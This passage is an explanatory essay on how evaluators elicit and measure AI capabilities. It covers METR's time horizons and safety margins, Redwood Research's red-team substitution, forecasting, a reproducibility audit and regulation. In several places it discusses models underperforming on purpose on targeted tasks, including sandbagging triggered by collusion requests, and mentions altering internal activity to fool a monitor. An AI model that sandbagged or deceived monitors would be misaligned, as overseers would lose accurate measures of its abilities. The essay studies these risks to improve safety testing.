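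Later teams have sometimes beaten published scores by a lot. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that changing the set-up raised success rates on two hacking benchmarks, CyberSecEval 2 and InterCode-CTF. Google's Project Naptime reached 100% on one category, attacks on computer memory.

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI's hacking abilities, opened two hacking competitions to anyone who had built an AI agent. AI teams finished in the top 5% of 400 teams in one competition and the top 10% of 8,000 in the other. The bounties totalled $7,500. Palisade recommends such contests as a supplement to benchmarks.

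If each team had a 50% chance of finding a major improvement, three independent teams would all miss it one time in eight. But teams read the same papers and start from similar scaffolds, so they would all miss it more often than that. An open contest brings in more varied ideas, but a developer may be unwilling to give hundreds of strangers an unreleased model, and a contest in making biological weapons would be unsafe.

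### Safety margins

A second team can find only improvements that are possible now, so METR's protocol also adds a safety margin for improvements from later elicitation or training before comparing the score with a risk threshold.

The protocol uses an older score than METR's 50% time horizon. It sorts tasks into seven levels, each covering tasks four times as long as the level below. The evaluator adds up the success rates at all the levels to get L, and converts the total into hours:

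H = 4^L / 60.

In one of METR's examples, an agent succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the first five levels and none at the last two, so L is 3.34 and H is 1.7 hours. If better elicitation later raised the fourth rate to 75% and the fifth to 35%, L would rise to 3.84 and H would double to 3.4 hours. If a new safeguard were required at three hours, the model's measured score would be below the threshold, but adding a margin large enough to cover this gain would put it above.

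The right margin depends on what the developer plans to do. Releasing the weights calls for a larger margin than offering the model through a company's own servers. Apart from its rough estimates from the GPT-4 scaffolding experiment, METR had little evidence for choosing a number.

METR offered a deliberately cautious limit of one hour. It thought a model scoring below that was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe through autonomous action, even after its developer scaled it up fourfold. It had no general recommendation it felt able to defend for higher scores. Leading models now have horizons of many hours on METR's newer measure, so the limit is no longer much help in assessing them.

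### When does elicitation put a limit on risk?

An evaluator can sometimes justify a limit without estimating every possible improvement. Redwood Research proposes replacing the people who might misuse a model with a red team, a group that plays their part and tries as hard as it can to get a dangerous result. The red team's best result is a reasonable upper limit on what the attackers could achieve if three conditions hold:

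- the red team is at least as capable as the attackers, taking account of numbers, skill and resources;
- its test task is close enough to the real harm that results on one can predict the other;
- the attackers have the same model and the same methods as the red team.

In Redwood's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for terrorists who act alone. The team probably outnumbers the terrorists of this kind who would use the model, and its members are probably more skilled. The developer only needs to know that the red team is at least as likely as an attacker to find a good prompt, not which prompt the attacker would choose.

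A red team of contractors is harder to compare with attackers who have more resources. A hostile state could employ more people than any evaluator, so the contractors' results would give only a lower bound on what the state could get the model to do. A less capable attacker may also get lucky and think of something the red team missed. A safety margin can cover small differences between what the red team and an attacker can elicit.

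The last condition becomes less certain to hold over time. A scaffold published next year may let an ordinary attacker do better than today's red team, and Redwood accepts that no red team can substitute for the whole machine-learning research community. Redwood suggests forecasting improvements and repeating the evaluation as methods advance. The red team should stay ahead of attackers because it can read the same new papers. If a new test shows that the model has become dangerous, the company can restrict access.

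This solution works only while the company controls the model. Once the company has published the weights, or a thief has taken them, it can't withdraw the model even if a later test reveals a danger. The decision then has to be based on a forecast of what people will be able to do with the model for as long as they have it.

Redwood uses a similar substitution for a model that might underperform on purpose. The developer trains a version of the model to do its best on dangerous tasks and uses it as a stand-in for the untrusted model. Training would probably remove a general reluctance to do harmful things, because that reluctance would appear in many training tasks, but it might not remove underperformance limited to one important task.

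Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains the model on five of them. If the model underperforms only when asked to collude with other models, and the collusion task is among the other five, training may never affect the underperformance. Adding more tasks of the same general kind may not help if only collusion triggers the underperformance. The investigators in the auditing game had this problem with Oak.

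Redwood wrote that models were probably not yet capable of such targeted sandbagging. The o3 results weaken that assumption, although they come from an artificial test. Redwood also proposed checking whether a model does unexpectedly badly compared with smaller models or with its own results on harder problems. That could work for programming, where evaluators know roughly what to expect, but it would be much less useful for an unfamiliar ability, such as altering internal activity to fool a monitor.

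### Forecasting later gains

A developer deciding whether to make a release it can't reverse needs to know how fast elicitation improves. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate this by extending the analysis of compute-equivalent gains to show a trend over time. They could estimate only very rough rates and concluded that the existing data were insufficient.

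Eli and Joel think learning how well different enhancements combine is particularly important. Two techniques that each improve a model as much as using five times the training compute could together match using 25 times the compute, but they might match little more than five times if both correct the same mistakes. Eli and Joel also want future experiments to measure dangerous abilities directly, because an average over ordinary tasks may be a poor guide to them.

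Forecasts of the scores themselves have also missed: the low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified from MATS and Apollo Research was soon far too low.

AISI suggests using elicitation to forecast capabilities, since what a model can do today with a lot of help may indicate what later models will do with less. Results on SWE-bench Verified fit this idea, because Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple scaffold scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in its best scaffold. But this is weak evidence for a general rule, because it comes from one benchmark that many developers were trying to improve on.

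Token budgets that are large enough for today's models may be too small for the next ones. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that for models from every release period it examined, performance levels off beyond some number of tokens, but this number has grown over time. It also estimates that about 25 times as much inference compute can make up for a tenfold reduction in training compute. An evaluator could use this ratio to estimate roughly what an attacker with a larger budget would gain, but it varies between tasks and holds only until performance levels off.

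AISI is also trying to predict high-budget results from runs with smaller budgets. The early part of a run gives some indication of how it will end. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes a method that chooses among eight attempts to repair software after seeing only the first steps of each. With the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra, judging the first 20 steps gave a success rate 1.4 points higher than the best method that judged complete attempts, and used 85% fewer tokens. Early steps were informative because agents rarely abandoned a wrong theory about the bug's cause.

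This helps an evaluator decide which of several runs to continue, but it doesn't show whether a much larger budget would let the agent complete new tasks. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) studies a problem closer to predicting the effect of a larger budget. It gives language models an agent's scores from the first 5% to 20% of a run's budget and asks them to forecast its best score later in the run. It then compares their forecasts with a baseline that assumes the best score won't change.

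When the score doesn't change, the simple forecast has no error, so no other forecast can beat it and the comparison doesn't work. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* therefore leaves those runs out of the main measure and reports them separately. They matter just as much to an evaluator deciding whether to stop, because a forecaster could be good at predicting how much an improving run will gain but bad at recognising a run that has nothing left to gain.

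## How mature is the field?

An evaluator can follow METR's or AISI's procedure carefully and still not know how far to trust the result, because the procedures are new and nobody has tested them much. In 2024, Apollo Research argued that testing AI models had to become a science before people could rely on it for important decisions, and described three stages a field goes through in becoming one.

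### Three stages, with aviation as the example

In a nascent field, researchers define basic terms and try out procedures, but agree on few of them. Apollo compares this to aviation in the early twentieth century, when pioneers were mainly trying to get aeroplanes to fly reliably. In a maturing field, companies, academics, auditors and governments agree informally on good practice, but not firmly enough to support comprehensive laws. Aviation was at this stage from about 1920 to 1950, a period that included the United States' Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the creation of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944. A mature field has formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence, and everyone knows in advance what follows from a given result. Aviation reached this stage after about 1960.

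Apollo also listed questions that a mature field should be able to answer:

- What exactly does a test measure, and do experts agree that it is a good measure?
- How much of the range of possible inputs does the test cover?
- Do the results hold under different conditions?
- Does someone who repeats the test get the same result?
- Can the tester give a statistical guarantee, such as that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 in normal use?
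- How well do results on today's systems predict what future ones will do?

Apollo considered the field nascent in 2024. Elicitation has since reached the middle stage in agreed practice, because government bodies from nine countries and the European Union now share a guide to it. The field has answered some of the six questions much better than others.

### What does a score measure?

Evaluators still disagree on whether a model's ability means its best or average performance. They have made more progress in checking particular measures, especially METR's time horizon.

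METR's calculation assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes the task harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for the models barely rises as the human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes, but it rises fairly steadily outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

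This makes ratios between horizons hard to interpret. The newsletter Understanding AI calculated that GPT-5, with a horizon of about three hours, could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds. Those tasks do take humans 5,400 times as long, but a factor of 15 in that ratio comes from the range between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian estimates that difficulty hardly increases. Fithian recommends reading horizons together with plots that show how well human time tracks difficulty, especially as test sets grow to include longer tasks.

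### Coverage and robustness

In 2024, people who ran safety tests broadly agreed that the existing ones could only spot-check a risk, not cover it fully. Building one set of tests can take a small team several months, and the result may still be faulty. Many of the 2,294 software problems in the original SWE-bench turned out to be unsolvable or too vaguely described. For its successor, SWE-bench Verified, skilled engineers had to check every problem by hand.

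An elicitation experiment also has to cover the possible prompts, tools and scaffolds, which is difficult because a method that works once may not work again. UK AISI wrote in 2025 that current methods were "often inconsistent and poorly transferable across models and tasks", which made it hard to accumulate insights or apply lessons elsewhere. Later experiments suggest that this is too pessimistic about some methods. No prompt layout suited every model, but GEPA's written advice and the HarnessCompass scaffold both helped models other than the ones used to develop them. An evaluator with a new model still has to test which methods work on it.

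Evaluators also have no accepted unit for measuring the effort they put into elicitation. One suggestion is to report the amount of computing needed to elicit a behaviour for the first time. That would work for repeated attempts or automated prompt search, but it would leave out the weeks an engineer might spend coming up with ideas.

The robustness of results has improved most. Apollo's main example of an unreliable result was the 76-point spread in scores from changing the prompt's layout, and one critic replied at the time that moderate fine-tuning would remove most such effects. Prompt wording now matters much less for capable models on well-graded questions, though agents on long tasks are still sensitive to their set-up.

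### Can anyone repeat the test?

To repeat someone else's test, a researcher has to know which model they used and how. *Frontier Lag*, an audit by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, measured how often academic papers give this information. They searched a large index of research for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. Of these, 18,574 tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. Most were in medicine or a mixed category, and the rest were in coding, law, education and scientific reasoning.

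A language model read the abstracts, and also the full text of the 4,766 papers for which a readable copy was available. These are the shares of full texts that stated each item, counting only papers to which the item applied:

| Item | Share of papers stating it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was switched on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
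| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

The last figure rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for those from early 2026. None of the 705 education papers stated every setting.

Papers are better at naming the model, though often not precisely. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals. Of these, 96.9% gave the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% reported whether the model had web access. In their much broader sample, Gringras and Salahshoor classified the strongest model tested as GPT-3.5 or older in 995 papers from 2025 and 2026. Only 207 of those papers named GPT-3.5 or an older model. Most of the others gave only the name "ChatGPT", which by then could have meant several models.

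That vagueness affects the audit's main result. Gringras and Salahshoor compared each paper's strongest model with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks and scores GPT-5 at 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, which is roughly 30% more than Claude Opus 4.5's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The median fell to about 9 when they treated papers that identified their model only as "ChatGPT" as using whichever model was current at the time.

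Dates matter more because most papers didn't give a test date, so the audit assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year lowers the median gap to 3.8 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.8. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.5 points. The direction of the result is secure, but its size depends mostly on an assumption that would have been unnecessary if more papers had reported their test dates.

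About half of the abstracts (52.5%) stated their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, although the researchers had tested particular models with particular settings. The audit found no significant tendency for papers reporting AI failures to use weaker models.

If nearly 99% of papers leave out something a reader would need, few outsiders can repeat the elicitation or tell whether a low score came from the model or from the way it was tested. But an unreported setting doesn't show that a test was bad, and Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the tests. Their search also missed roughly 40% of the relevant papers on the topics where they checked.

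The specialist evaluators do better. METR releases data from its tests, which allowed Fithian to re-estimate its time horizons. But that repeated only the analysis, not the elicitation. To rerun the agents, an outsider needs access to the same models, and developers retire old ones.

### What METR found about elicitation and model versions

As evidence, *Frontier Lag* says METR showed that differences from elicitation are "much larger than differences across model versions". The source is probably METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4 agents, which doesn't support so strong a claim.

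In that experiment, OpenAI's post-training added 26 points, which METR called "comparable" to the effect of moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own scaffolding work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. So even if all of OpenAI's post-training counts as elicitation, its effect was about as large as the difference between the two models. It is at least as reasonable to count that training as part of the model, because the base GPT-4 and the June 2023 release are different versions. The versions then differed by 26 points and elicitation added 8, which is close to the opposite of the audit's claim.

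The same confusion affects an example in the audit. Gringras and Salahshoor start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine downgrades, such as removing reasoning, tools or a good scaffold. Multiplied together, the downgrades leave about 12% of the original score, or 9.9%. Only three of the nine factors come from direct measurements on that benchmark, and each of those also involves a switch to an older model, so the example can't show how much of the fall comes from worse elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor say it is only an illustration.

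### How certain are the numbers?

Evaluators now routinely report error margins, and for the best models the margins are very wide. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the top of the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon went from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

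The reported margins also leave out some of the error. METR takes the average time of the people who completed a task and treats it as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times, and the confidence intervals grew by 14%. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that some experts fail. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 12 hours could really be about 5 hours or 28.

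The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all the horizons too high by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow. But the growth rate could be wrong too if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and this possible bias remains untested. For now, an evaluator can be more confident about the speed of progress than about whether a particular model's horizon is above or below a limit of, say, ten hours.

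Apollo's example of a guarantee, a bad outcome less likely than 1 in 10,000, is not out of reach as a matter of arithmetic. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the probability of seeing no bad outcome in n independent runs would be

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ,

which falls to 5% at about 30,000 runs. A tester who saw none in that many runs could therefore claim the guarantee with 95% confidence. At $10 a run, this would cost about $300,000. But the guarantee would cover only the conditions from which the tester drew the runs. More runs reduce random error and leave the elicitation gap where it was.

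### Can evaluators predict the next result?

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that went out of date within weeks. In January 2026, the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up and gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Then METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take that number literally, since its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

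By November, leading models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is around the top of her range, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

A forecast of this kind extends a trend in what evaluators measured. It doesn't predict how much more someone could get out of a given model with better elicitation, which a developer needs to know before releasing the weights. Some evaluators think a mature science could make that prediction and state it as probabilities. They would record the money, staff time and computing spent on elicitation, predict what ten or a hundred times as much would achieve, and tighten safeguards if the top of the predicted range crossed a threshold. Sceptics reply that, with current evidence, such a prediction would largely be expert intuition expressed as a number. The sceptics seem to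 be right so far, because the attempt to estimate how fast enhancements improve had too little data to give more than rough rates.

### Why abilities are getting harder to measure

METR updated its time horizons on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

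One cause is that the tests are almost too easy for current models. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, its horizon depends on a handful of very long ones, so the November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, citing The Information. METR's description of its original data gives about seven months for 2019 to 2025, so the current pace is nearly twice that of the original trend. Press accounts instead compare the new figure with four months, which they attribute to METR's original chart.

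The other cause is that much important work cannot be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

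Accounts of these results differ slightly. Faisal says that no model cleared the bar on work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. By either account, models have improved at this work but are still much weaker at it than at coding. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. OpenAI has similarly found that its models do worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original ones.

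Elicitation is especially hard on tasks that have no automatic check. Automated prompt search, choosing the best of a hundred attempts and reinforcement learning all need a quick way to score attempts. If a METR researcher has to read every proposed evaluation, a tester can run perhaps dozens of trials, where GEPA used thousands. Models may score lower on judgement than on coding because they lack judgement, or because evaluators have done much less to elicit it. Evaluators can't tell which from the scores alone, and a bigger elicitation gap on judgement tasks would make the difference between the two abilities look larger than it is.

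### Learning from tests that models already pass

When models outgrow a benchmark, evaluators usually build a harder one. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from UK AISI, LASR Labs and several other institutions, proposes getting more information out of the old one. Two models may both answer a question correctly and receive the same score, even though their transcripts show that one took a direct route and the other blundered towards the answer.

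To test the idea, the researchers pretended that existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity had run out of difficulty:

1. They grouped models by the half-year of their release. The models from one half-year served as references for predicting the abilities of those from the next.
2. They called a question saturated if the three best reference models all answered it correctly, and set the harder questions aside.
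3. They measured each model's true ability, θ*, on the harder questions, using the kind of statistical model from educational testing that compares ability with difficulty.
4. They gave each prediction method only transcripts in which a model had answered a saturated question correctly, along with the reference models' known abilities. The method returned an estimate, θ̂, for each new model.
5. They scored the estimate by its squared error, (θ̂ − θ*)².

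The best method had a language model compare two transcripts at a time and judge which showed more ability. Its average error for 16 new models was 0.26, which was 5.3 times smaller than the error from giving every new model the average ability of the reference models. Scoring transcripts one at a time, or using measurable features such as their length, did not significantly improve on using that average.

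An average squared error of 0.26 means a typical miss of about 0.5 on the ability scale, while the simple guess typically missed by about 1.2. If a model would get a question right half the time, and the curve relating ability to success has a slope of 1, an ability estimate that is 0.5 too low would predict a success rate of 38%, and one that is 1.2 too low would predict 23%.

The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. New models are usually better than old ones, so a guess based on the previous half-year's average will tend to be too low. Comparing the method with an extension of the recent trend would have been a stricter test.

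Judges that had only older models for reference also underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025. In mathematics and science, comparing transcripts did no better than the simple guess in four of the ten periods tested. The method is least dependable when models start working in a new way, which is when evaluators most need a warning.

The method also depends on seeing the model's reasoning. When the researchers hid it, the average error in cybersecurity rose from 0.20 to 0.75, and the error more than tripled in coding and science too. Developers often withhold the reasoning of their commercial models, so an outside evaluator might have to use the less accurate version of the method. And because the method compares models as they performed in a particular set-up, it can't measure how much a better scaffold or a larger token budget would have improved their performance.

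### What laws and company policies require

Governments and companies already rely on these measurements. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", which are to be judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". Companies that sign the Act's accompanying code of practice, published in 2025, are asked to use state-of-the-art elicitation, to keep the risk of under-eliciting a model low, and to match what the people likely to misuse the model could do.

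The leading companies made similar commitments in their safety policies of 2024 and 2025. Anthropic promised to test models without the safety training that makes them refuse, and to consider what a realistic attacker could add with scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. OpenAI intended its tests to approximate everything the assumed adversary could extract from the model. Google DeepMind aimed to give models suitable scaffolding, so that it would test the systems people were likely to build with them.

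These are sensible aims, but an auditor would have trouble checking them. "State of the art" means as good as the best current practice, which may still miss a great deal. To decide whether a company has matched an adversary, the auditor has to know what the adversary could do. A strong red team can approximate what amateurs could do, but not what a hostile state could do.

One threshold in Anthropic's current policy, in effect since July 2026, depends on measurement in a different way. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic will consider it met if overall capabilities are improving, or are expected to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating that research. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently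 meet" the threshold. Based on METR's published findings, Cotra thinks it already has.

METR's estimates of growth rates are more reliable than its estimates of capability levels, so a threshold based on the rate of progress avoids some of the uncertainty about levels. But a change in elicitation can look like a change in the rate of progress. AISI's trend in cybersecurity was about 60% steeper with a large token budget than with a small one. If evaluators improve their scaffolds and raise their token budgets when they start testing a new generation of models, some of the apparent acceleration will come from the change in elicitation.

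### What outside evaluators get to see

Key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations (Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026). How much the public learns from this access varies considerably.

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered METR's assurance checklist, a set of questions meant to establish whether the test results could be misleading. According to *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident in the capabilities it had measured. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. This was a clear improvement on the o1 evaluation, which METR had to stop early. METR still had to rely on OpenAI's answers for facts it couldn't check.

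METR's deepest access so far has been at Anthropic, where it spent months studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing information. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

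Anthropic's reason is plausible, and revealing research methods could increase the risk. Even so, readers can't check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusions, whereas aviation authorities don't have to take a test's result on trust. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so two competent teams might have read it differently.

Some evaluators argue that outside testers should get better access than any customer, including the ability to fine-tune the model and versions of it that don't refuse. A few people testing for a few weeks with only a customer's access will almost certainly find less than all the customers together. OpenAI gave METR such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and doing the same for every major release would improve elicitation more than additional guidelines would.

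### Should standards wait for the science?

One objection to Apollo's programme is that standards, institutions and influence on policy come from a body of knowledge, and a field can't create that knowledge by writing the standards first. Biology has less firm limits than physics because the things it studies are messier, and writing standards can't change that. If elicitation is more like biology, a formal standard written now could oblige companies to follow methods that soon turn out to be poor. METR's one-hour limit, which models soon outgrew, shows how this could happen.

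Companies release new models every few months, so they and their regulators can't wait for the field to mature and will use whatever tests exist at the time. As models approach capability thresholds, test results will also start to affect decisions worth billions of dollars. A company that has to delay a release will then have a strong reason to dispute the test, possibly in court, and an evaluator with no agreed method will struggle to defend it.

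The objection is strongest against standards that fix a method or a number. Nobody knows enough to say that twenty prompts, 50 million tokens, or a month of work is sufficient for every model. The objection is much weaker against standards for reporting, which don't require a theory of elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist that journal editors and reviewers would enforce. Research funders would require the same information and pay for access to current models. Researchers already know which model they tested, on what date, and whether it had tools. Writing this down takes minutes, and the science the objectors want to wait for can't accumulate without it.
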